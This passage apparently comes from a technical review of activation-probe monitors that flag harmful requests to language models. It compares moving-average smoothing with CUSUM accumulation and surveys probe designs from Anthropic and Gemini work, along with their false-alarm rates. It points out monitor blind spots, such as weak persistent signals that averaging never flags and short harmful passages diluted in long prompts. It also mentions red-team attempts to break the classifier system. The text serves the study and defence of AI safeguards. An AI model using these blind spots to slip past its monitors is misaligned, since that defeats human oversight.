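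A moving average drops or discounts older scores, so weak evidence doesn't keep adding up. If the cutoff is 1 and every score is 0.5, the average settles at 0.5 and the monitor never raises an alarm. A CUSUM that subtracts 0.25 per token would gain 0.25 each time and eventually reach any threshold. Smoothing therefore suits signals that are noisy but strong for a few dozen tokens, while a CUSUM can also detect weaker signals that last much longer. Even without smoothing or a CUSUM, each probe score partly reflects earlier text, because the activations at each token depend on the text before it.

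Cunningham and colleagues trained probes with and without the smoothing and compared them at cutoffs that refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Fewer attacks succeeded against the probes trained with smoothing. All the probes used the moving average at test time, so the experiment measures only the benefit of smoothing during training.

When the smoothed score passes the cutoff, a larger classifier examines the exchange, and the system refuses only if a weighted average of the two scores is high enough. In a month-long trial on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of it to the larger classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as a share of all queries. Testers found one serious vulnerability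 in about 198,000 attempts to break the whole system, which is little evidence about the smoothing alone.

How many tokens to average over also depends on the length of the harmful passage. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) use probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, including short ones hidden in very long prompts. If 50 tokens out of 10,000 are suspicious, they make up only 0.5% of an average over the whole prompt. One of their probes therefore uses the highest single-token score from each of several detectors. Another uses the highest average over any 10-token window, which smooths out isolated spikes without diluting a short passage.

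He, Sel and colleagues found in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) that smoothed probes still raised false alarms on technical terms in harmless biology questions. They trained a probe on the average of the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows, with a penalty for uneven scores in harmless text. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, they report a 35.55% improvement in power over strong streaming probes.

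They attribute the gain to requiring several windows to agree. But the windows move forward one token at a time, so a single extreme token appears in up to 16 windows and can raise all eight of the highest window scores. The penalty on uneven scores may therefore account for more of the improvement than they suggest. In use, their monitor still compares a moving average with a cutoff.
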